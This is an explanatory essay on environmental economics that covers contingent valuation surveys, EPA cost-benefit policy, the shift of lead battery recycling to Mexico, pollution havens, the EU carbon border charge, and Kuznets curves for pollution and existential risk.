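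Both sides had sponsors with billions of dollars at stake. Alaska paid for Carson's survey, and Exxon sponsored much of the criticism. Carson's *Contingent Valuation Surveys* lists Diamond, Hausman, Desvousges and Kahneman among those who testified for oil and chemical companies.

### Starting point or hopeless

They gave this testimony to a panel that NOAA had appointed to help it write rules for assessing damage from oil spills. Kenneth Arrow, who helped prove the first welfare theorem, and Robert Solow, another Nobel laureate, chaired it. In the *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993), the panel took the criticisms seriously. It expected surveys to overstate what people would pay, since they do so even for ordinary goods. In one study, people said they would buy up to 50% more strawberries than they actually did. The panel also doubted that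 people kept their budgets in mind when they answered. A household that says it would pay $50 to prevent one spill probably can't pay $50 for each of a thousand other environmental programmes.

The panel still concluded that good surveys were "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process". It recommended long interviews, preferably in person, and a yes-or-no vote on a stated tax, with reminders of what else the money could buy. It said it would treat a survey as unreliable if the answers did not vary adequately with the size of the damage. The Alaska survey had already followed most of this advice, but everyone in it had valued the same spill, so it could not compare answers for spills of different sizes. People who expected a worse spill were willing to pay more, which Carson and colleagues count in the survey's favour. But this may be because people who worry more about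 the environment both expect more damage and offer more money.

Nearly two decades later, Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless*, argued that little had improved. He thought survey respondents were often "essentially inventing their answers on the fly". He wanted governments to give the surveys no weight until researchers solved these problems, and to rely instead on expert estimates of the cost of restoring the environment, or on the political process.

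In the same issue of the journal, Carson argued that a government that refuses to estimate a value ends up using one anyway. It values the good at zero if it leaves the harm out of its calculation, and at infinity if it bans the harmful activity outright. He agreed that many surveys were poor but compared a well-designed one to an official ballot, because people who think the government might act on the result have a reason to answer honestly. He also pointed out that in real markets, as in surveys, people demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013), in *From Hopeless to Curious?*, accused Hausman of reviewing the evidence selectively, though they did not claim to have settled the argument.

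How much these flaws matter depends on the decision. If the Alaska survey overstated the loss tenfold, the true figure would be $280 million. A court could not then fairly charge Exxon $2.8 billion, but a rough estimate can still be good enough to decide whether tankers need escorts, because even $280 million is 70 times the value of the lost recreation.

### Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and began a much larger spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The American government commissioned another survey, which Richard Bishop and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2017. The team included Carson, as well as Kevin Boyle, who had worked on Exxon's bird study.

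This time the researchers tested whether people responded to the amount of damage. One version of the questionnaire described oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation, and the other added harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, young sea turtles and other animals. The average household would pay $136 to prevent the injuries in the first version and $153 to prevent those in the longer one, which comes to $17.2 billion across the country. People offered more to prevent more damage, unlike the shoppers in Georgia. But the survey can't show whether $17 was the right amount for the added injuries, and it did not include the adding-up test that Diamond and Hausman had asked for.

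BP agreed in 2015 to pay up to $8.8 billion for damage to natural resources. The governments had based their claim on the cost of restoration, much as Hausman recommended.

### Refusing to set a price

In the Alaska survey, about 18% of respondents protested, unprompted, that Exxon or the oil companies should pay for the escort ships. They offered to pay much less than otherwise similar people, so the survey recorded their opinion about who was responsible as a low value for Prince William Sound.

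The philosopher Mark Sagoff argued that people's judgments as citizens can differ from their choices as consumers. He asked his students about a plan to build a Disney ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Most would have liked to ski there and few would have hiked there, but nearly all opposed the resort. A study of travel costs would have favoured building it. Sagoff thought such questions call for public debate about what is right, and that adding up what each person would pay cannot replace it. Adding up payments also gives more weight to the wishes of the rich, as markets do.

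Many people also find it offensive to put a price on life, especially if the price varies. In 2003, after older Americans protested, the EPA gave up an alternative calculation that valued people over 70 at 37% less than younger adults.

A law that protects something without pricing it can also be overridden. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam in Tennessee to protect the snail darter, a small fish, holding that Congress had regarded the value of endangered species as "incalculable". Congress then created a committee that could grant exemptions. The committee refused to exempt the dam, mainly because finishing it would cost more than it was worth. Congress exempted it anyway in 1979, and the fish lost its habitat even though both the Court's ruling and the economic calculation had favoured protecting it.

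### Clean air without a dollar value

In January 2026 EPA stopped giving a dollar value to the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, starting with a rule on power plant turbines that burn fossil fuels. Umair Irfan reported for Vox that the agency argued its earlier estimates had given people "a false sense of precision" and said it would resume them once it had enough confidence in its modelling. Michigan Public's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* quotes a spokeswoman saying that EPA was still considering the health effects themselves.

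Critics replied that EPA still counts the cost to industry in dollars, which makes the unpriced benefits easier to ignore. Suppose a rule costs companies $500 million a year and prevents 200 deaths. At $10 million per life, the benefits are $2 billion, four times the cost. If EPA puts no dollar value on preventing those deaths, it can reject the rule without admitting that it considers $2.5 million too much to spend to prevent a death.

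The uncertainty is usually a reason to publish a range. In this example, the rule would be worth having at any value of life above $2.5 million. Janet McCabe, EPA's deputy administrator under President Biden, pointed out that cost estimates are never perfect either. Jeffrey Holmstead, who ran the agency's air office under President George W. Bush, said the law does not require EPA to put benefits in dollars, and that it had not done so for some toxic pollutants, but that a sophisticated comparison of costs and benefits is impossible without trying to do so.

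The change matters less for the national limits on air pollution, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that EPA must set them to protect health without considering cost. *EPA Air Standards and Public Health Risks* (Jones, 2026) reports, citing a Harvard tracker, that in June 2026 an appeals court upheld the stricter 2024 limit on fine particles.

In September 2026, EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for power plants, which had also reduced other pollution. Researchers outside the agency still put a price on the health effects. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026) estimates that this repeal, together with finished and proposed rollbacks for cars, will cause 95,000 early deaths between 2032 and 2050. It values the health benefits lost from the power plant repeal alone at more than twice what EPA says the repeal will save.

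## How a US lead rule moved battery recycling to Mexico

When the EPA compares the benefits and costs of a rule, it normally counts only effects in the United States. In January 2009 the agency cut its limit on lead in outdoor air from 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre to 0.15. Mexico's limit stayed at 1.5. Over the next six years, American exports of used lead batteries to Mexico quadrupled, and mothers living near Mexican recycling plants had more underweight babies.

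A pollution haven is a jurisdiction that attracts polluting industry because its rules are weaker. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2022), in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, traced the effects of the American rule to births in Mexico. They knew of no earlier study linking a rich country's environmental rule to health in another country.

### From American air to Mexican births

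About 90% of the refined lead produced in the United States in 2009 came from old batteries. Recyclers can reduce their emissions by filtering the exhaust and enclosing the plant. One estimate put the cost of meeting the new limit at $9.6 million a year across 14 plants, or about $10 per tonne of lead, which sold for roughly $2,000 a tonne at the time. It is surprising that so much work moved when the average cost was so low, but old plants may have faced much higher costs. Five of the 15 American plants operating in 2007 had closed by the end of 2014.

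Tanaka and colleagues first checked whether the rule had reduced lead in American air. They used monitors within two miles of lead-emitting plants to compare places that had been above the new limit with places already below it. Lead had averaged 0.549 micrograms in the places above the limit, and it fell by 0.242 micrograms more there than in the places below it. Most of the plants above the limit were battery recyclers.

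Better filters could have caused all of this, so the next step was to look at trade. Exports of used batteries to Mexico were roughly flat from 2005 to 2008 and began rising sharply in mid-2009. Mexico was the only poorer country that could legally take them, because the United States never ratified the Basel Convention, the treaty on trade in hazardous waste, and has separate agreements only with Canada and Mexico.

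Mexican recyclers grew much faster after the rule than before it, while similar industries stopped growing:

| Growth in value added | 2003–2008 | 2008–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Battery recycling in Mexico | 62.2% | 243.2% |
| Other Mexican metal industries (average) | 77.5% | −2.2% |

To measure the effect on health, Tanaka and colleagues compared mothers within two miles of a recycling plant with mothers two to four miles away who gave birth in the same hospital in the same year. A recession or a change in hospital care should affect both groups alike. Before the rule, 12.8% of babies born near the plants in Ministry of Health hospitals, which mainly serve poorer families, weighed less than 2.5 kg. That share afterward rose by 4.8 percentage points relative to babies whose mothers lived farther away, and average birth weight fell by 38.5 grams. Across all hospitals, the share rose by 2 percentage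 points, from 9.5%. Private hospitals and other public hospitals showed no clear effect.

The increase of 4.8 points is large compared with the 0.2 points that Janet Currie and colleagues found among American mothers living within a mile of a new industrial plant. Battery recyclers emit far more lead than most plants do, and the mothers in Mexico had little access to good health care, which may explain the difference. The timing is harder to explain, because low birth weights jumped in 2009 and then stayed about level while battery exports kept growing. Nobody systematically measured lead in the air outside Mexico City, so the study infers exposure from distance. However, the two groups of mothers had not been diverging before 2009, and the trade and production figures also support the study's conclusion.

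The study does not show whether the rule did more harm than good, because it did not measure the benefit to Americans living near the plants, who also tend to be poor. Mexico brought in stricter rules for its own recycling plants in January 2015.

### How often industry moves

The battery case is a counterexample to the World Bank's 2020 statement that strict rules could in theory drive polluters to developing countries, "but this has not happened". It may be an unusual one, because old batteries and recycled lead are fairly easy to transport, whereas many industries that spend heavily on pollution control are difficult to move.

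Early studies found little sign that regulation moved industry, and one reason may be how they measured the cost of regulation. Suppose half of an industry's plants are dirty and spend 10% of their revenue on pollution control, while the clean half spend 2%, for an average of 6%. A new rule raises the dirty plants' costs to 14%, and they all move abroad. Imports rise, but the average cost falls to 2% because only the clean plants remain. A researcher comparing imports with average costs would conclude that imports rise when regulation costs less.

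Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, tried to avoid this problem using data on 130 American manufacturing industries and their trade with Canada and Mexico from 1977 to 1986. They predicted each industry's pollution control costs from factors outside the industry, such as how much other industries polluted in the states where it operated. Industries whose costs rose most had the largest increases in net imports. For the average industry, the effect was about 10% of the total growth in trade. In a 2004 version of the paper, Levinson and Taylor estimated that it was more than half for the 20 industries most affected by regulation. These figures depend on a model of trade, and according to a later review quoted by Tanaka and colleagues, they may not measure cause and effect if the model is wrong.

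Even so, relocation explains little of the improvement in American air. Suppose a country's factories emit 10 kg of pollution per tonne of steel and 2 kg per tonne of furniture. If they make 50 tonnes of each, they emit 600 kg. If they switch to 20 tonnes of steel and 80 of furniture, and the country imports the missing steel, its emissions drop to 360 kg, although no factory is any cleaner. The country could also reach 360 kg by keeping the original mix and cutting pollution per tonne by 40%.

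Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker (2018), in *Why Is Pollution from US Manufacturing Declining?*, found that air pollution from US manufacturing fell by 60% between 1990 and 2008 while output grew substantially, mostly because manufacturers made the same products with less pollution. In their model, stricter regulation explains most of the fall, rather than trade or productivity. These figures could still hide some relocation. If a battery maker stops melting down scrap and buys recycled lead from Mexico, it makes the same product with less American pollution.

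The evidence that lower trade barriers send polluting industries to countries with lax rules is weaker. These industries often need a lot of capital, so freer trade can also pull them towards rich countries, which tend to have more capital and stricter rules.

### The race to the bottom

A race to the bottom requires governments to respond to one another by lowering their standards, or at least refusing to raise them. Mexico did not weaken its lead limit to attract American batteries.

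Suppose two states compete for ten factories. Each factory brings its host state $10 million a year in wages and taxes. Under weak rules it also does $4 million of harm there, which strict rules would prevent. If both states have the same rules, they get five factories each. If only one has weak rules, it gets nine. The table shows each state's net gain in millions of dollars, with state A's first:

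| | B has strict rules | B has weak rules |
|---|---|---|
| A has strict rules | 50, 50 | 10, 54 |
| A has weak rules | 54, 10 | 30, 30 |

If state B has strict rules, state A can raise its gain from 50 to 54 by weakening its own. If B has weak rules, A gets 30 with weak rules and 10 with strict ones. B faces the same choice, so each state ends up with 30, when each could have had 50 if both had kept strict rules.

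The outcome depends on how much harm the factories do. If each factory does $6 million of harm, a state that weakens its rules alone gets 36 instead of 50, so neither of two strict states has a reason to weaken its rules. Two weak states would still keep their weak rules, because tightening alone would reduce a state's gain from 20 to 10. At $9 million, strict rules are better whatever the other state does. But this assumes that each government counts all the harm. A government may weaken its rules even when the total loss is large if it listens mainly to factory owners or if its factories' smoke blows into the next state.

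The economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab showed in 1988 that governments competing for firms need not lower their pollution standards if they can attract firms in other ways, such as lower taxes. Residents then have no reason to accept more pollution than the extra income is worth to them. The legal scholar Richard Revesz added in 1992 that states forbidden to compete on pollution would probably compete on something else, such as worker safety.

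There is some evidence that American states compete by enforcing their rules less strictly. Neal Woods (2006) found that states enforcing surface mining rules more strictly than their competitors tended to relax enforcement towards their competitors' level, while more lenient states did not respond. David Konisky (2007) found that states also responded to their competitors when enforcing federal air, water and waste laws, but not mainly by weakening enforcement. Per Fredriksson and Daniel Millimet (2002) found that states tightened their rules when neighbours had strict ones and largely ignored neighbours with weak ones. Researchers found no general decline in standards after the Reagan administration gave states more control over environmental policy in the early 1980s.

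These studies are better at detecting rules that governments weakened than rules they never passed. If Mexican officials had considered a stricter lead limit in 2009 and dropped the idea for fear of losing jobs, the records would show only an unchanged limit.

### The California effect

Strict rules can also spread. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's limits on car exhaust. California began regulating exhaust before the federal government did, and the Clean Air Act let it keep stricter standards than the rest of the country. The California market was too large for carmakers to give up. Once they had designed cleaner cars for it, they had less reason to oppose similar rules elsewhere. From 1977 other states could adopt California's standards, and in 1990 Congress raised the national standards to roughly the same level.

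The effect also reached Europe. German carmakers already fitted catalytic converters to the many cars they sold in California. When Germany pushed for stricter European limits in the 1980s, these carmakers had less to lose than French and Italian companies that sold mostly small cars at home.

California's influence depends on federal permission as well as the size of its market. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions revoking approval of the state's newest car and truck standards, and California sued.

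The California effect works best when the rule applies to the product itself. A car that meets an exhaust limit is cleaner wherever someone drives it. But recycled lead is the same metal whether it comes from a clean plant or a dirty one, so a buyer cannot tell from the lead how much the plant polluted. A government that wants to influence pollution abroad has to find out how foreign factories made the goods it imports.

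### Charging imports for their emissions

Relocation is a bigger problem for climate policy than for rules on local pollution. When a lead recycler leaves the United States, the air near its old plant still gets cleaner, but a steelworks that leaves Europe emits carbon dioxide that does Europeans as much damage as before. Tanaka and colleagues cite a study by Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr, who found that countries with targets under the Kyoto Protocol cut their own emissions but imported goods whose production had caused more emissions.

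The European Union has dealt with this risk by giving its heavy industries free emission permits. It is now replacing them with the carbon border adjustment mechanism, a charge on imports of steel, cement, aluminium, fertilizers, electricity and hydrogen. Importers have to buy certificates for the emissions from making these goods, at a price linked to the EU's permit price.

Suppose a permit costs €80 and making a tonne of foreign steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide. The importer's full charge is €160. If the steelmaker has already paid €10 per tonne of carbon dioxide at home, the importer deducts €20 and pays €140. As long as European steelmakers still get some permits free, importers get a matching reduction. If free permits cover 1.5 of the two tonnes, the importer owes €40 before any deduction. The EU plans to phase out the free permits by 2034.

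The deduction gives other governments a reason to price carbon themselves. If the exporting country charged €80 a tonne, it would collect the whole €160 and the EU would get nothing. *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026) reports that the EU now recognizes Turkey's permit scheme for the deduction. India opposes the charge but has agreed to work with the EU on carbon pricing and emissions monitoring.

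The charge applies to goods imported since January 2026, but nobody has paid it yet. Certificates go on sale on 1 February 2027 (Silva, 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*), so it is too early to measure the effect on emissions. But small Indian steel firms already report higher costs and weaker European demand (Das, 2026, *EU’s carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure*).

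Exporters may be able to avoid much of the charge without reducing their total emissions. In *A guide to the EU CBAM*, a report from the climate group Sandbag, Neder (2026) estimates that Chinese exporters would owe €1.385 billion a year by 2034 if their goods had average Chinese emissions. If China sent Europe only its cleanest products, the bill would drop to €303 million. Exporters would then have a net gain of €147 million, because European prices will rise as the free permits disappear. Sending only the cleanest products would be easy for flat steel, since the exports covered by the charge are only 0.8% of China's production. The dirtier steel would go to other buyers, and world emissions could stay the same.

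Manufacturers can also avoid a charge on steel by turning it into parts before shipping it to Europe. Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to extend the levy to 417 more products made largely of steel or aluminium from 2028. The deal also allows temporary exemptions in "serious and unforeseen circumstances", and still needs formal approval.

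Many exporting countries regard the charge as protectionism. Russia took the EU to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2025, complaining of discrimination "under the pretext of climate policy", as S&P Global's *Russia targets EU carbon policies in WTO showdown* (2025) reported. The WTO set up a panel to hear the case in September 2026. WTO rules require members to treat all trading partners equally and not to favour domestic goods over imports, as Garg's *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO* (2026) explains. Russia also argues that the free permits are an illegal export subsidy, because the EU considers exports when deciding which industries get them.

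The EU can reply that the charge is meant to make foreign producers pay the same carbon costs as European ones. But equal treatment is part of the problem for poorer countries, which have contributed less to past emissions. The Paris Agreement lets them choose their own targets, yet their exporters will face a carbon price set in Europe. The Montreal Protocol also used trade to put pressure on outsiders, but it was a treaty that gave poorer countries extra time and money to comply, whereas the EU introduced its border charge on its own.

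## Does rising wealth bring protection?

Mexico adopted stricter rules for its battery recyclers in 2015, six years after the American limit on lead took effect. By then economists had been arguing for more than two decades about whether countries like Mexico would pollute less as they grew richer. The environmental Kuznets curve is the hypothesis that pollution first rises and then falls as a country's income per person grows. It is named after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested in 1955 that income inequality follows a similar path.

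### The first estimates

In 1991 Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger studied the likely effects of the planned North American Free Trade Agreement. Environmental groups feared that the growth it brought would make Mexico more polluted. David Stern recounts in *The environmental Kuznets curve after 25 years* (2015) that they compared income per person with air measurements from cities around the world. Sulphur dioxide and fine smoke rose with income up to about $4,000–5,000 per person, roughly Mexico's income at the time, and then fell. Suspended particles seemed to fall even at low incomes.

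In a 1995 article, Grossman and Krueger added measurements of oxygen, sewage bacteria and heavy metals in rivers. Most of the turning points, where pollution began to fall, came before income reached $8,000 per person. They thought the strongest link between growth and lower pollution was policy, because richer citizens demanded stricter rules, and that growth did not reduce pollution by itself.

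The economist Wilfred Beckerman was less careful, writing in 1992 that becoming rich was "the best – and probably the only – way" for most countries to get a decent environment. The World Bank also promoted the idea that year, relying on research by Nemat Shafik that had found several exceptions. As incomes rose, access to clean water and sanitation improved steadily, and city air got worse before it got better, but rivers deteriorated, and rubbish and carbon dioxide per person kept increasing.

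Part of this pattern makes sense if people mostly pay for benefits they receive themselves. A family that pays for a clean water supply drinks the water, and the residents of a city that controls its smoke breathe the cleaner air. But when a country cuts its carbon dioxide emissions, most of the benefit goes to other countries.

### How to compute a turning point

Researchers usually look for the curve by fitting this equation to data from many countries and years:

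ln *E* = *a* + *b*₁ ln *Y* + *b*₂ (ln *Y*)²

*E* is pollution per person, *Y* is income per person and ln is the natural logarithm. Most versions also let *a* differ between countries and years. If income rises by 1%, pollution changes by about *b*₁ + 2*b*₂ ln *Y* percent. When *b*₁ is positive and *b*₂ is negative, this number shrinks as income grows, and it reaches zero when ln *Y* = −*b*₁/(2*b*₂). The turning point is therefore an income of exp(−*b*₁/(2*b*₂)).

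With *b*₁ = 4.05 and *b*₂ = −0.2, ln *Y* at the turning point is 4.05/0.4 = 10.125, which is an income of about $25,000.

| Income per person | Change in pollution from 1% more income | Pollution as a share of its peak |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | +0.64% | 60% |
| $10,000 | +0.37% | 85% |
| $25,000 | 0 | 100% |
| $50,000 | −0.28% | 91% |
| $100,000 | −0.56% | 68% |

Pollution peaks at the turning point and then declines slowly. In this example, people with $100,000 still pollute more than people with $5,000.

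The turning point is also sensitive to small errors in *b*₂. If *b*₂ were −0.18 instead of −0.2, the turning point would be about $77,000, an income that few countries have reached. If *b*₂ were −0.22, it would be about $10,000. One carbon dioxide study that Stern reviews reported overwhelming statistical evidence that *b*₂ was negative, but its average turning point was $378,000, which is so high that emissions would keep rising with income in any real country.

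### Why pollution might fall

If an economy doubles in size and nothing else changes, its pollution doubles. Total pollution falls only if pollution per dollar of output falls faster than output grows.

One possible reason is that people want cleaner air as they get richer. A family that can barely afford food will accept a smoky job, while a richer family may prefer clean air to a second car. In simple economic models, pollution falls with growth if extra consumption loses its value quickly and producers can easily find cleaner methods. But Stern points out that these models assume polluters already pay the right price for the harm they do, which means somebody has already dealt with the externality. A London family that wanted clean air in 1950 could get it only through a change in the law.

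Richer economies also tend to move from manufacturing into services, and an insurance office emits much less than a steelworks. They may send dirty production abroad, as American lead recyclers did. They may also use better technology, because a regulator requires it or because it saves money. Technology can spread to poorer countries before they get rich. By the early 1990s, many of them already used low-lead petrol, although others used petrol with a lot of lead.

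Stern finds that cleaner technology, especially equipment designed to cut emissions, accounted for most of the reduction in pollution. The shift to services and changes in fuel mattered in some countries but less on average, and moving production abroad had little effect, if any. This is encouraging for poor countries, because if rich countries had become clean mainly by moving their dirtiest industries abroad, the last countries to develop would have nowhere to send theirs.

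### What later tests found

Grossman and Krueger measured pollution in city air, which tall chimneys can improve without reducing a country's total emissions. Factories and people also tend to spread out from city centres as a country develops. In 1994, Thomas Selden and Daqing Song studied total emissions and found a turning point for sulphur dioxide at an income of $10,391 per person, about twice what Grossman and Krueger had found for city air.

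Later researchers added more poor countries to the data and found even higher turning points. Stern and Michael Common put the turning point for sulphur emissions at about $9,000 using only rich countries and at over $100,000 using a wider sample. Another team re-examined an updated version of Grossman and Krueger's data and found that reasonable changes in method could move the turning points or make them disappear.

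Income and emissions also both change gradually over decades, which makes it easy to find a relationship that isn't there. In one test, researchers generated pairs of unrelated artificial series that drifted over time, and found a Kuznets curve in 40% of the pairs.

To reduce this problem, Stern and his colleagues compared growth rates instead of levels. They found that, with other factors held constant, emissions from energy and industry rose by about 0.9% for each 1% of growth in income per person, with no sign that this relationship would reverse at any income a real country would reach. But emissions of sulphur and several greenhouse gases tended to fall by 1% to 1.5% a year for reasons unrelated to a country's own growth.

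Together, these two effects can look like a Kuznets curve. Suppose emissions rise by 0.9% for each 1% of growth and fall by 1.2% a year for other reasons. In a middle-income country growing by 6% a year, emissions rise by 4.2% a year. In a rich country growing by 1%, they fall by 0.3%. On a chart of the two, wealth would appear to have reduced pollution, although growth was pushing emissions up in both countries. The Kuznets curve fit better for fine particles in the air, which peaked near the average income in the sample, though Stern could not estimate the peak precisely.

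For greenhouse gases, the results conflict. *Economic growth and environmental quality*, a meta-analysis of 588 estimates from earlier studies, found no support for the curve. Sorge and Neumann (2020), in *Beyond the inverted U-shape*, studied carbon dioxide in 69 countries from 1971 to 2014 and didn't find the curve in rich, middle-income or poorer countries. They argue that the usual equation is biased towards finding the curve because it can bend only once. If emissions rise and then level off, the best fit may show them starting to fall. When they used an equation that can bend twice, emissions tended to rise, fall and then rise again.

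Bettarelli, Furceri and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental Kuznets curve and green regulation*, reached the opposite conclusion using data from about 190 countries between 1989 and 2022. They found that carbon dioxide emissions per person rise with income up to about $25,000 and then fall. Their data cover more countries than Sorge and Neumann's and more recent years, when many rich countries were replacing coal. But a decline in those years could come from cheaper gas and solar power, from climate policy or from wealth itself, and a study's answer depends on how well it separates these causes.

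The $25,000 is also an average of very different figures. According to Bruegel's *Yes, there is an Environmental Kuznets Curve* (2025), a co-author's summary, the turning point is around $35,000–50,000 in advanced economies and $5,000–18,000 in emerging and developing ones. A country with an income of $20,000 per person could be before or past its emissions peak, so income alone is a poor predictor of when its emissions will fall.

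Policy seems to matter more than wealth. Bruegel reports that strict climate policies make emissions fall faster and that carbon taxes have an especially large effect. In countries with policies stricter than those in about three quarters of the sample, growth neither raises nor lowers emissions. If wealth protected the climate by itself, emissions should still fall as these countries get richer. The result fits better with Grossman and Krueger's original view that income helps mainly by making strict policy more likely.

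### Damage that remains

Even a country that follows the curve exactly may do permanent harm on the way. Suppose it emits 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in its first decade of growth, then 20, 30, 20 and 10 million in the next four. By the end, its emissions are back where they started, but it has released 90 million tonnes, a third of it after the peak decade. Smoke leaves the air within days or weeks, but much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries, so the planet keeps warming until emissions get close to zero.

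A depleted fish stock may recover, but the northern cod stock took almost two decades after the 1992 fishing moratorium to begin growing again. The United States is many times richer than it was when the passenger pigeon went extinct in 1914, but no amount of conservation spending will bring the species back. Researchers have looked for a Kuznets curve in the number of threatened species, but that number can fall either because species recover or because they die out.

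In a related objection, Kenneth Arrow and several colleagues argued in 1995 that advice to grow first and clean up later assumes the damage will not be bad enough to stop the growth. If a country ruins the soil or fisheries it depends on, it may never become rich enough to pay for the cleanup.

Much of the world was also further from the turning point than early readers of the research assumed. Some estimates put the peak near the world's average income, which suggested that pollution would soon start to fall. But most people earned well below that average, because a few very rich people pulled it up. Selden and Song, and separately Stern and colleagues, calculated that global pollution would keep rising for a long time even if the curve was real.

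### The existential risk Kuznets curve

Some economists think existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, could also rise and then fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that technology can increase this risk but also makes people richer and therefore willing to pay more for safety.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) set out the mechanism in detail in an earlier version of the paper. Technology sets the most that people could consume, *A*. A planner chooses the share, *x*, that they do consume and gives up the rest for safety, for instance by paying for disease surveillance or banning dangerous products. The yearly risk of catastrophe is proportional to *A*^α *x*^β. In the main example, α is 1 and β is 2, so if people consume everything they can, doubling *A* doubles the risk. If they instead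 keep their consumption at its old level, *x* falls to one half and the risk falls to half its old level (2 × ½² = ½).

The planner doesn't spend on safety at first, because poor people have more urgent uses for the money. The example assumes that when someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth about 65% less to them. Giving up a dollar for safety therefore hurts less as people get richer, while they would lose a better life in a catastrophe. Once people are rich enough for safety to be worth buying, the planner spends a growing share on it. Consumption still rises, but more slowly than technology would allow.

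The risk has to keep falling for civilization to have a long future. If the risk stays at 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 37%, and the chance of surviving forever is zero. If it starts at 0.1% a year but halves every century, the chance of surviving forever is about 87%. In the model, the risk falls fast enough only if an extra dollar loses more than half its value when consumption doubles. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this fits most of the evidence on how people value money.

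Their simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. In it, the yearly risk is about 0.1% now and begins to fall around 2049. The chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65%. The simulation is an illustration rather than a forecast, because they chose some of the numbers to make the curve easy to see.

In the model, faster growth can make people safer in the long run because they spend less time in the dangerous period. Jumping ahead by ten years today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, despite higher risk in the next few years. In the 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

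Whether faster growth brings protection depends on where the danger comes from. A stockpile of nuclear weapons is dangerous for as long as it exists, so reaching a safer world sooner helps. But if the danger comes from inventing new things, and each invention has a fixed chance of causing a catastrophe, inventing them faster means taking the same chances earlier. Never making the most dangerous inventions would be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the effect of faster growth on this kind of risk is ambiguous.

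The philosopher David Thorstad objected to a still earlier draft, in which risk depended on how much people consumed. According to a summary of his paper, he thought the worst risks probably come from technology itself. In the newer model, better technology directly raises the risk unless the planner responds, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers his objection.

### Rivalry and ignorance

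The model has one planner who acts for everybody and knows how large the risk is. Critics object that this leaves out most of the problem. A planner for the whole world would have no reason to build nuclear weapons, with no rivals to threaten. Governments built thousands because they feared each other, and the richest governments built the most.

Growth may help with one part of the problem, free-riding among countries. Suppose ten equally large countries could each gain $50 billion worth of safety from a programme that costs $100 billion. A planner would pay for it immediately, because the total benefit is $500 billion, but no country will pay for it alone. If consumption doubles and people value safety as they do in the example above, they will give up about 2.8 times as much money for the same safety, so the programme will be worth about $141 billion to each country. Any one of them would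 then gain by paying the whole bill, provided the cost hasn't risen too, but it would do so later than a planner would have.

Rising wealth helps much less with rivalry. Richer people will also pay more to avoid being conquered, and their government may spend the money on weapons that endanger everyone. Companies can have a similar problem. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. Beyond a critical market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. In some versions of the model, consolidation or limits on the firms' resources make people better off.

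People also have to know about a danger before they will pay to reduce it. In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh points out that fire insurers can learn from long records of house fires, but nobody has such a record for human extinction. If governments underestimate the risk, they will spend too little however rich they are. Governments also get little credit for preventing a disaster, since voters never see the disaster that was avoided. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a worse case, in which the values of a very powerful AI system become fixed before people realize that the risk is rising.

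Current spending suggests that poverty is not the main obstacle. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. Leigh cites a model by the economist Charles Jones in which spending at least 1% of national income on reducing the risk from AI is often justified, even for people who care nothing about future generations. One percent of world income is about $1 trillion a year. Ord's figure is probably much too low, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner note, because it leaves out the cost of regulations and of work that also prevents smaller disasters. But actual spending would have to be thousands of times higher than his estimate to reach $1 trillion.

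Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could weaken or reverse their result. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, however fast technology advances, so speeding up technology can turn a future with some chance of survival into one with none. They reply that growth still makes people willing to pay for strict regulation sooner. Slowing technology would therefore reduce total risk only if the policy failure were severe and lasting enough to outweigh this benefit. They also stress that their argument doesn't count against regulating dangerous technologies, since growth in the model makes people safer mainly through regulation.

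Leaded petrol shows that such failures can last a long time even in a rich country. The United States was already one of the world's richest countries when the fuel went on sale. Its income per person more than doubled over the next fifty years, but Americans burned more lead.

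## How long protection took across the cases, and why

Americans waited about half a century for protection from leaded petrol, while the ozone treaty came 13 years after the first clear warning. In the table below, the delay runs from the first credible warning to the year a government adopted an effective rule, meaning one after which the harm fell substantially.

| Unpriced good | First credible warning | First binding rule | First effective rule | Delay (years) | State today |
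|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London's air (coal smoke) | 1880 | 1853 | 1956 | 76 | Coal smogs gone |
| The Thames (sewage) | 1849 | 1858 | 1858 | 9 | Far cleaner |
| Stable climate | 1897 | 1990 (Finland's carbon tax) | None yet | 129 so far | Still warming |
| American air (leaded petrol) | 1922 | 1924 (local bans, later lifted) | 1973 | 51 | Cars lead-free, old lead still in soil |
| American air and lakes (sulphur dioxide) | 1972 | 1971 | 1990 | 18 | Power station emissions down over 90%, lakes slow to recover |
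| Ozone layer | 1974 | 1978 (US spray ban) | 1987 | 13 | Recovering, with Antarctica last, around 2066 |
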